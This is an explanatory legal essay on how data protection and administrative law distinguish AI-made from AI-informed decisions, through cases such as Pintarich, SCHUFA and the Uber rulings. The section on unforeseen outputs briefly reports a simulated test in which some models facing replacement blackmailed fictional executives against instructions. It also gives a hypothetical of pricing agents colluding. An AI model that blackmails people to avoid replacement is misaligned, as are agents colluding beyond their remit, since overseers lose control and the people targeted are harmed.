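# AI-informed and AI-made decisions in law: who decides when a system produces an outcome nobody foresaw

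## The distinction and why law draws it

An AI-informed decision is one that a person makes with the help of an AI system whose output influences the decision enough to matter legally. In an AI-made decision, which statutes usually call "solely automated", the system's output determines the outcome without meaningful human involvement. Both kinds occur wherever organisations sort large numbers of people, as in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Data protection law draws the distinction most explicitly, but versions of it also matter in consumer, administrative, contract and liability law.

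The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the main types of AI output in its *Definitions* as predictions (an applicant will not default on a loan), recommendations, and classifications (an email is spam). Newer systems also write text and take actions. An organisation can act on an output automatically, so that a low score triggers a rejection, or give it to someone who considers it alongside other information before acting.

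Most of the difficulty sits in the word "meaningful". Human involvement is meaningful when a person can and does weigh the matter, and can change the outcome before it takes effect. Two workplace examples in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), show the contrast. In one, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay rate for each shift, and nobody reviews the figure. That decision is AI-made. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The warning rests on a machine's records, but the manager took the decision. (The guidance came out for consultation in March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, so anyone relying on the draft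 should check for one.)

Whether a decision is AI-made or AI-informed can affect both its lawfulness and the rights of the person it concerns. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts AI-made decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. UK law is now more permissive, but it still forbids such decisions when they draw on specially protected data, such as health records, unless a listed condition applies. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that a UK job applicant whom a system rejects on its own can expect to be told that the employer uses automated decisions, and can contest the result and ask for a person to review it. An applicant rejected by a recruiter who properly read the file does not get these extra rights, though discrimination law and many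 other rules still apply. Some statutes cover some of the decisions that fall between the two categories by imposing duties when a system's output materially influences a human decision.

Liability can also shift. The developer of a system is whoever builds or supplies it, and the deployer is whoever uses it on or for other people. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports an expert panel's conclusion that, under English law, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm the system causes while running by itself.

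Since AI-made decisions carry more duties, organisations have a reason to describe their tools as only supporting decisions, and there is some evidence that employers get the label wrong. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had called their tools decision-support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how often employers get the label wrong. If anything, volunteers are probably more careful than other employers.

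### Three questions that people run together

When an automated process goes wrong, there are three separate questions: who decided, who controlled the outcome, and who is responsible. They can have different answers, but people tend to ask "who did this?" and expect one name.

Asking who decided classifies a decision as either made by a person or determined by a system's output. The duties described above depend on that classification.

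Control over an outcome means having the authority, information and practical ability to change it. Someone can officially make a decision and have very little control over the outcome. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS explains that people with formal authority may not use it because overriding the system is risky if it later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to dispute its output.

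People who make no decisions can also have control. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a medical example in *AI and the Law* (2025). A healthcare provider using a diagnostic system has immediate control because it can stop using the system, but it may have had little say in the design. The firm that prepared the training data is far removed from the patient but may have shaped the system a great deal.

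Responsibility is about who must answer in law. The system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and courts have to find a person or a company instead. They first attribute the system's action to somebody, which means treating it as that person's or company's own. Liability then means making somebody pay or bear some other legal consequence. A company may well be responsible for an outcome that none of its staff chose or could have changed. It's also possible that nobody is liable, which lawyers call a liability gap. The Law Commission points out that a gap is not automatically a defect, since plenty of harm that humans cause leads to no liability either.

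How common such gaps will be is disputed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on unintended harms in 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concludes that English law can largely cope without a special AI liability regime, as reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in the real world a user has decided to deploy AI for some purpose, and that the choice to use it, or sometimes not to, causes the harm in most real examples. He may be right about most cases, but tracing responsibility to the choice to deploy leaves open who made the particular decision that hurt someone and whether anybody could have stopped it.

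Mixing up the questions leads to bad inferences. A manager's signature doesn't show that the manager decided anything, let alone could have known what was wrong. And a company doesn't escape liability just because a computer made the decision.

### Where the rule came from

The rule against leaving certain decisions to machines goes back to France. *France* (Lanna, 2026) traces the first standards for public algorithms to the country's data protection law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*. Section 2 of that law set two thresholds. Judges could not base a decision appraising someone's conduct on *any* automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private firms could not base such a decision "solely" on that processing. Section 3 let people know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them. Only a few countries had similar rules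 before 1995, according to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000). Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required every member state to grant a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates things like creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced it.

Bygrave quotes two reasons the European Commission gave for the distinction while it was drafting the directive. People have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose that chance if an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". The Commission also feared that a computer's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Bygrave adds a concern for human dignity, which *The right to a human in the loop*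 (Jones, 2017) also explores in the history of European data protection law.

The fear of abdication concerns AI-informed decisions, in which a human is present but defers to the machine. Article 15, however, covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Bygrave's reading closes part of that gap by counting a decision as solely automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes official, regardless of whose name is on it. Even on this reading, Article 15 did not cover decisions in which a reviewer assessed the result but trusted it too much.

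Better automated tools would weaken only some of these reasons. If the tools became clearly more accurate than people at some task, deferring to them would look less like abdication and more like good sense. Greater accuracy would not affect the interest in taking part or the objection to being judged by a machine at all.

### Why an output may be unforeseen

When the Commission warned about abdication, the most advanced technology it named was the expert system, which applies rules written by human specialists. Such a system can contain mistakes, but it gives the same output for the same input, and someone can, at least in principle, read its rules. Most modern AI learns its own patterns from data, which makes unforeseen outcomes much more likely. An unforeseen outcome is an output or effect that the person using the system did not expect, whether or not they should have. The Law Commission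 remarks that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". An output may surprise its user for four main reasons.

One source of unforeseen outcomes is random variation. A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for the same input. Developers often build this in by having a language model choose at random among likely next words. Turning that off doesn't always remove the variation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites work by Atıl and colleagues in which repeated calls to hosted models gave different results under settings meant to be deterministic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probabilities that models assign to each token (a word or piece of a word) varied over 50 runs. The range was below 0.01% for about 90% of tokens and reached 5% for only about 1%. Small variations could still matter where two words are nearly tied, or where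 an organisation uses a hard cut-off and someone is right on it.

A system can also give the same answer to the same input every time and still be too opaque to predict. Sometimes this is because its method is secret. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that the Law Commission discusses, the sentencing court had relied partly on a reoffending score from COMPAS, a tool whose method was a trade secret. Publishing the method would not always help, because a large learned model is a mathematical function so complicated that even its designers struggle to say why it produced a given output. The standard example in hiring is a model that Amazon later discontinued. *Invisible Filters* (2025) recounts that the model learned from male-dominated hiring data and penalised CVs containing terms like "women's chess club". The penalty came from the training data, not from any instruction to prefer men.

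Some systems also change after deployment, because they keep learning or because the developer retrains them on new data or swaps in a newer model. Earlier test results then no longer show how the system behaves. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models pairs of CVs that were identical except for the candidate's name, and found a racial bias that reversed direction between model generations. The size and direction of the bias also depended on how the user worded the prompt. The study compared separate models, so it isn't evidence about a single model drifting in use, but the result is much the same for an employer that tests a tool once and then accepts an upgrade.

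Finally, a system may choose its own means to a goal. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps, such as planning a holiday and booking it. Its choices can be excellent, as when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that expert observers thought unwise until it helped win the game. But an agent can also do things its user would never have agreed to. The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of pricing agents from two rival firms colluding without either firm's knowledge. It also describes an experiment in which an AI developer gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information in a simulated business. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over their goals, some blackmailed fictional executives, even when expressly instructed not to. The test was contrived and doesn't show how often deployed agents behave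 this way. But some surprise is unavoidable, because people give an agent a goal so that they don't have to spell out the steps.

Running the same case several times will expose random variation, and repeating a bias test after each update will catch some changes. Neither helps much when an agent takes an approach nobody thought to test.

### A hiring example

The following case is invented, but the set-up is ordinary. The ICO tells jobseekers that software can score their applications, and that a score below a threshold can mean rejection before any recruiter looks. It also cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more automation and AI in recruitment over the next five years.

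An employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. A hiring tool scores each applicant and rejects the 600 who score below 40 before anyone looks at their applications.

The remaining 400 applications go to a recruiter, who sees each one with its score. The recruiter invites 50 people to interview and turns down 350. Of those invited, 47 are among the 50 highest scorers, so the recruiter chose three lower-ranked applicants over three in the top 50.

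The tool is also retrained every month. After the third retraining, it starts to mark down applicants with career gaps on their CVs, although nobody asked for this.

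## What counts as a decision, and whether a machine can make one

Lawyers have two rival ideas of what a decision is. On the mental conception, somebody has to reach a conclusion and then express it. On the outcome conception, a decision is any outcome that rests on an evaluation of a person and affects them, whatever produced it. When 600 people get an automatic rejection, whether a decision has gone against each of them depends on which conception applies.

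Machines make decisions all the time under the outcome conception, but they make none under the mental conception unless the law counts computation as thinking. The same events usually count as decisions under both conceptions, because most people mean what they write. The exception is when a system produces something that nobody intended.

### The tax letter

That happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed about A$1.16 million, roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest.

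An officer named Celantano took on the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location, and he never read it. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it called a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on time. Three weeks later, Celantano told the accountant that the office was still reviewing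 the interest. In May 2015 it refused most of the request and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later told Pintarich that the letter had been a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled part of the interest.

Pintarich challenged the 2016 decision. He argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, so it had nothing left to decide. All three judges thought his reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one.

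Moshinsky and Derrington JJ, in the majority, held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some objective sign of that conclusion. The letter was a sufficient sign, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, and nobody else had considered the request. He had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, which the majority treated as a separate matter. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) describes the two elements as requirements of a valid decision, but the majority went further and held that there was no decision at all unless somebody had reached a conclusion.

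The formula came from *Semunigus*, an immigration case in which nobody doubted that a tribunal member had made up his mind. The court had to decide whether he had finalised the decision before more submissions arrived. The majority in *Pintarich* conceded that the formula might not suit every issue, and that the result might look unfair and leave people less able to rely on official letters, but they expected such cases to be rare.

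Kerr J, who dissented, did not expect such cases to be rare. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr J saw no difference between him and an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. Nobody could safely rely on a letter if officials could disown it because it didn't match their thoughts.

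The majority's position has some merit. Parliament let officials cancel interest only when they were satisfied of certain things, and nobody had been satisfied of any of them. It would be odd if a stray sentence in a template could give away a third of a million dollars of public money. But Kerr J's approach would still have let agencies correct some mistakes because, as he noted, an agency can sometimes treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue that. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter had created a contract, or that his reliance on it prevented the office from going back on it, but the court ruled that he had raised those points too late.

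*Pintarich* involved a mail template and no AI, but its reasoning matters more for AI than for templates. On a strict reading, the majority's test would mean that claimants never get a decision when a system processes their claims and nobody looks at them, because nobody has a mental process about any claim. The case doesn't establish that people can't challenge automated outcomes in court. It was about whether an official had used a particular power, and the majority said that cases on what courts can review gave little help. Still, the test makes the existence of a decision depend on evidence that is almost all held by the agency, and Pintarich had no way of knowing what Celantano had or hadn't thought.

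### Decisions as outcomes

Data protection regulators take a broader view. The ICO's draft guidance defines a "decision" as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. A machine can do the analysis, so a decision in this sense doesn't require a mind.

The ICO does not count everything a system produces. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to take, and whose system then accepts or refuses each card. A human made that decision and the system only applies it. The contrasting example is a lettings platform. Its system analyses a person's letting history, ratings from landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or blocks the lease of an expensive property. This system evaluates the person, so the ICO treats the outcome as a decision that the system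 makes. (It may still be too trivial to regulate. A film recommendation is a decision in the ICO's sense, but not usually a significant one.)

The contrast is hard to apply between the extremes. Suppose a landlord's system blocks anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. A human chose the rule, as with the cards, but it sorts people by their conduct. Now suppose the rule is a formula that combines 20 such facts. At some point the rule becomes an evaluation, but the ICO gives no test for identifying that point.

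Predictability explains the difference between the cases better than timing does. A person who sets a simple rule can tell exactly who will fall on each side of it, while a person who sets up an evaluation leaves that to the system. The ICO says that designing a system is not meaningful human involvement because the designer works long before anybody's case comes up, but that is equally true of whoever chose the payment cards, so timing can't separate the cases. If predictability is the difference, a decision belongs to the human only as far as the human could have worked out the result in advance.

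The law of a single country can give "decision" several meanings. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, gives examples from Australian law. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal's statute, a decision includes doing or refusing to do "any other act or thing". In judicial review, a decision is generally something final or operative. New privacy rules, which apply from 10 December 2026, also cover a failure to decide.

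The OAIC asks about a job site whose algorithm promotes an engineering vacancy mainly to men, so that a qualified woman never sees it. Nobody has rejected her, and she doesn't know the vacancy exists. On the outcome conception, this still seems to be a decision about her, since the algorithm evaluated her and she lost an opportunity. But the site then makes an enormous number of decisions every day. The OAIC planned to publish guidance by September 2026, which would be worth checking when applying the new rules.

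### Finding the decision in a chain

If outcomes can be decisions, a single loan refusal may involve several. A credit agency calculates a score, a bank's software compares it with a threshold, and an employee signs the refusal. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, discuss the problem of "locating decisions", as the scholars Binns and Veale called it. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If only the last step counts as the decision, an organisation can exempt the whole process by having a person exercise some discretion at the end.

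Davis and Schwemer argue that a score or recommendation can itself be a decision, even if a human decision follows. One objection is that this makes the word "solely" in Article 22 pointless. They reply that only the earlier, automated decision falls within the article. That answers the objection, but it also means that a conscientious reviewer at the end would no longer take the organisation outside Article 22 if the score had already done significant harm.

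The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the German court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

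The CJEU held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The argument has three premises, one for each condition of Article 22:

1. A credit score can be a "decision", because the word is broad enough to cover acts that affect a person in many ways.
2. SCHUFA's scoring is based solely on automated processing, because it is automated profiling.
3. The score significantly affects the person, because a bank that sees too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

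The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so the first premise rests mainly on an explanatory recital under which a decision "may include a measure". A broad reading is plausible, but the Court based it partly on the effects that decisions have, and significant effect is supposed to be a separate condition. If anything with a significant effect is a decision, the requirement that there be a decision adds nothing. The recital's examples, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, are also closer to final outcomes than to scores.

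Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise, but it depends on the first. The fact that no human took part in calculating the score settles the matter only if the score is the decision. If the decision were the bank's refusal, the Court would have needed to know what the bank's staff did.

The third premise is factual and came from the German court. Frequent refusals don't quite prove that the score caused them, since a careful lender might often reach the same answer independently. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave, and that the case went back to Germany partly to establish whether the score had played a determining role. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but not when it sends it to another.

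The main objection is that the ruling makes a supplier a decision-maker even though it may not know the outcome. SCHUFA may not know whether the bank lent the money, and its legal position depends on how heavily someone else relies on its score. The remedy also fits badly. Article 22 can give people a right to human intervention, but SCHUFA's staff can only recheck the score, not grant the loan.

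The CJEU answered that treating the bank as the only decision-maker would leave a gap, because OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA and the bank generally would not have one. I find this persuasive about explanations, since only SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score, but much less persuasive about who should reconsider the loan. Still, the Court's reasoning allows the bank's refusal to be a second decision with its own duties, and a supplier that wants to know its legal position can ask its customers how they use its scores.

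Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that, in practice, Article 22 now applies to service providers that generate scores. Australia's new privacy rules instead put the duty on whoever "arranged for" a program to make or assist a decision. The OAIC suggests that a firm that hosts software for approving applications, but doesn't use it, may only be operating the software rather than arranging for it to make or assist decisions.

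### When an officer signs

Canadian judges have tended to look for the decision in the last step of the process. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit in the Federal Court of Canada. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara was not satisfied that the man would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The man argued that the decision was based on AI, in the form of Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications.

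Justice Brown held that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. Prehar reports in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but thought this irrelevant. The court's job was to ask whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. Setting the decision aside because of AI would "elevate process over substance".

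Prehar points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it. The department says that Chinook isn't AI. It describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays information from the file and neither makes nor recommends decisions (cited in Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). If that's right, *Haghshenas* is a poor test of how a court would treat a system that evaluates people.

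It also doesn't contradict SCHUFA. The CJEU was deciding how far a data protection rule extends, and it had a finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal. Justice Brown was reviewing whether one refusal was reasonable, and he had no evidence that the tool had influenced it.

Later applicants have done better when they attacked the officer's reasoning instead of the software. The applicant in *Raja* lost for lack of evidence that Chinook had made the process unfair, while *Safarian* succeeded because the stock phrases in the refusal made no sense on the facts. In *Khosravi*, the judge warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada set aside a refusal because the reasons didn't answer the evidence, without blaming Chinook. But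 the judge cautioned, as Karas and Asadi recount, that systematically deleting what the tool produces may not be best practice. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* suggests that judges may be starting to require "clear evidence" about the use of AI. Applicants will struggle to provide it if the department has deleted the material.

The question of where the decision is made is sharper for a different tool, which Prehar describes as sorting applications by complexity. It appears to approve eligibility automatically in the simplest cases, while officers review the rest. Prehar argues that these approvals are interim decisions, and on the outcome conception he is surely right. The Chinook cases don't settle the point, because the department's automation systems run separately from Chinook, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024).

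### Treating a computer's decision as an official's

Legislatures can avoid some of this argument by specifying whose decision it is. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that the minister could make. A deeming provision, which treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is, then makes these the minister's decisions, even though the minister did not consider the visa applications. In *Pintarich*, Kerr J cited a similar provision about business names as a sign that the law already accepts decisions without human thought.

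The legal fiction establishes that there is a decision and whose decision it is. An agency can't disown a refusal on the ground that only a computer was involved, and an applicant can't attack it merely because no authorised person considered it. The provision fills the gap left by the majority in *Pintarich* for the decisions it covers.

The legal fiction that a program's output is an official's decision doesn't settle whether the decision is good, or even lawful. Many powers depend on an official being satisfied of something, such as the "special circumstances" that can justify cancelling tax interest. Treating a program's output as the official's decision does not clearly mean that the official was satisfied. If a program wrongly grants visas, a literal reading of the fiction makes those the minister's decisions. A narrower reading would limit the fiction to what the minister arranged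 for the program to do.

A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office used its template system to write letters, and nobody had arranged for it to decide who should pay interest.

People may not know when the fiction applies to them. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 Australian government agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed their use of automation in decision-making in the information they must publish. For 74%, the reviewers could not tell whether the agency used it.

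### The 600 rejections

On the mental conception, the employer made one decision, about the cut-off, and perhaps none about the 600 applicants whom the hiring tool rejected. Whoever chose the cut-off may never have heard of any of the applicants, and nobody reached a conclusion about any of them. *Pintarich* concerned a public power and would not bind a private employer, but its reasoning leads to this result. On Kerr J's test, there were 600 decisions, because the rejections were part of the employer's normal practice and anyone who received one would take it for a decision.

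There are also 600 decisions under the ICO's definition. The employer's cut-off differs from the payment-card rule because it acts on a score that evaluates the applicant, although in both cases a human set the rule and the system applied it. The employer could compare the two more convincingly if the tool had rejected only people who lacked a licence the job required. If an outside developer calculated the scores, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the developer may have made 600 decisions as well. In one respect the case is stronger than OQ's, because a low score here always leads to rejection.

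The choice of conception matters more once the retrained tool starts rejecting people because of their career gaps. The employer could truthfully say that nobody decided to penalise career gaps. On the mental conception, those applicants come close to having no decision to complain about, which is roughly what happened to Pintarich. Each of them does have one on the outcome conception. That conception is clearly better for working out who can challenge a rejection, because an applicant needs to challenge it just as much when the employer didn't foresee it either. What the employer's staff had in mind is still relevant to whether anybody discriminated on purpose.

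## Decisions made without meaningful human involvement

If each of the 600 automatic rejections is a decision, the next question is whether a person took any real part in it. The answer affects how the rejection is treated under EU and UK data protection law and under California's rules on automated decisions, which start applying to existing users of the technology in January 2027. Under all of these rules, a person's presence alone doesn't count as real involvement.

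### The test in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

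In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, even though the article is worded as a right. An organisation therefore needs one of the exceptions whether or not anyone objects.

The ICO interprets significant effects fairly broadly. It says a decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, as when an agency refuses a visa or issues a fine. Other effects count if they matter about as much, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The ICO also considers an online game likely to qualify if it profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The same decision can affect people very differently. A frozen bank account may be an inconvenience to someone with other savings but could leave someone else unable to pay rent. Unless an organisation can confidently tell these people apart,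 the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Read literally, Article 22 would be almost useless, because an employer could escape it by having someone click "send". The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in joint guidelines. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, the Dutch data protection authority (the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

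Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if an organisation takes it with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

Under Article 22B, an organisation can base a solely automated decision on specially protected data only with explicit consent, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or the law requires or authorises it. The contract and legal grounds also require a substantial public interest. An organisation cannot justify a solely automated decision by relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a category of pre-approved purposes for which it does not have to weigh the impact on people. Otherwise it needs only an ordinary legal basis for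 using the data, plus the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

Wrongly believing that a person made a decision therefore has different consequences for employers in the EU and the UK. The EU employer may have had no right to make the decision at all, while the UK employer has usually made a lawful kind of decision without the required safeguards.

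Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to settle hard cases, or to approve a weak form of review that a court would have rejected.

The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, sets similar rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with adverse effects. The police can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The original decision is still solely automated, and the person it affects may not learn about it until later, if at all.

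### What the person has to do

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
2. be able to influence the outcome
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
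5. consider the relevant data and other factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the guidance was still a draft in June 2026.

The second and third criteria are similar, but a person can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a junior recruiter who can flag a doubtful rejection to a manager has some influence over the outcome but no authority to change it.

The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone, so spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement. If an employer checks one automatic rejection in 20, the other 19 applicants have received a decision that no human looked at. Spot checks are still a good way to find out whether a system works.

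Data entry doesn't count as meaningful human involvement either. A clerk who types an applicant's details into a system supplies the information, but only the system weighs it. Designing the system doesn't count because it happens too early to affect any particular case.

For the same reason, a person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. In the ICO's example, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That decision is solely automated, however good the later review. The customer has a right to the review because the decision was AI-made, so it would be circular to treat the review as proof that it wasn't. Some useful systems can therefore never have meaningful human involvement. If a bank has to block a suspicious payment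 within a fraction of a second, no person can consider the decision first, and the bank will have to provide the safeguards instead.

Profiling makes meaningful involvement harder because, according to the ICO, profiles are often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. A manager can check a record of late arrivals against the employee's account. It is much less clear what the manager should check if a system predicts that an employee will probably resign within a year.

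The ICO's fifth criterion covers the data on which the decision was based. The AP goes further and wants reviewers to consider everything relevant, which may include facts the algorithm never had. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to do this. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look large enough to suggest fraud, but a person would recognise the typing error.

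These examples give a good reason for having a reviewer. A reviewer who has only the system's data can catch mistakes in how it weighed the facts, but can't correct for facts it lacked. The AP doesn't conclude that reviewers should always seek more information. Asking people for it can burden them, and data protection law limits how much an organisation should collect. The AP also accepts that reviewers have their own biases, and that removing these can be an argument for using an algorithm.

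The AP thinks meaningful intervention is generally easy to organise for systems that follow simple written rules, and harder for those that learn their own patterns from data. That creates an awkward result for modern AI. The systems most likely to surprise their users are also the ones whose outputs a reviewer is least able to question. (The AP published this document for consultation in March 2025 and planned to revise it later that year.)

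### Uber and Ola

Regulators' guidance doesn't bind courts, and few courts have had to decide how much human review is enough. The leading rulings come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided several cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems had treated them. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions covered by Article 22, and much of the dispute was therefore about whether humans had really taken part in the decisions.

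Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company argued that a specialist team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had not had a chance to give their side to the people who Uber said had made the decisions.

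In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' earnings and to the "fraud probability score" that Ola calculated for them.

Under the Uber ruling, a company that has a review team must still be able to show what the team did in the individual case. The ruling also supports the AP's view of what a reviewer is for, since a driver accused of fraud may know things that Uber's data cannot show, such as why a journey took an unusual route.

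Still, the ruling gives less guidance than its fame suggests. The judges did not say how long a reviewer should spend on a case or how often reviewers should disagree with the software. They found that Uber had not proved meaningful human involvement, but they did not find that its reviewers in Kraków had never considered the drivers' cases. A company with better records might have won on similar facts. The rulings also don't bind courts outside the Netherlands, though their reasoning closely matches the ICO's draft.

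### California's version

California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

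"Substantially replace" sounds as though it covers a system that does most of the deciding while a person does the rest. The definition is narrower than that. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, and there is human involvement only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
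- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* human decisions, so it would have applied to many AI-informed decisions. The regulator dropped that wording before finalizing the rules.

The Californian test is close to the ICO's, but two differences could change the result. California requires the reviewer to understand the output, whereas the ICO also wants them to understand the system's logic and limitations. A recruiter who knows that 70 is a good score, but not how the tool calculates it, might pass the test in California and fail it in the UK. But California also expects the reviewer to analyse other relevant information besides the output, which is closer to the AP's position.

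A Californian business covered by the rules must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology was used, and in some cases let people opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out for a tool it uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

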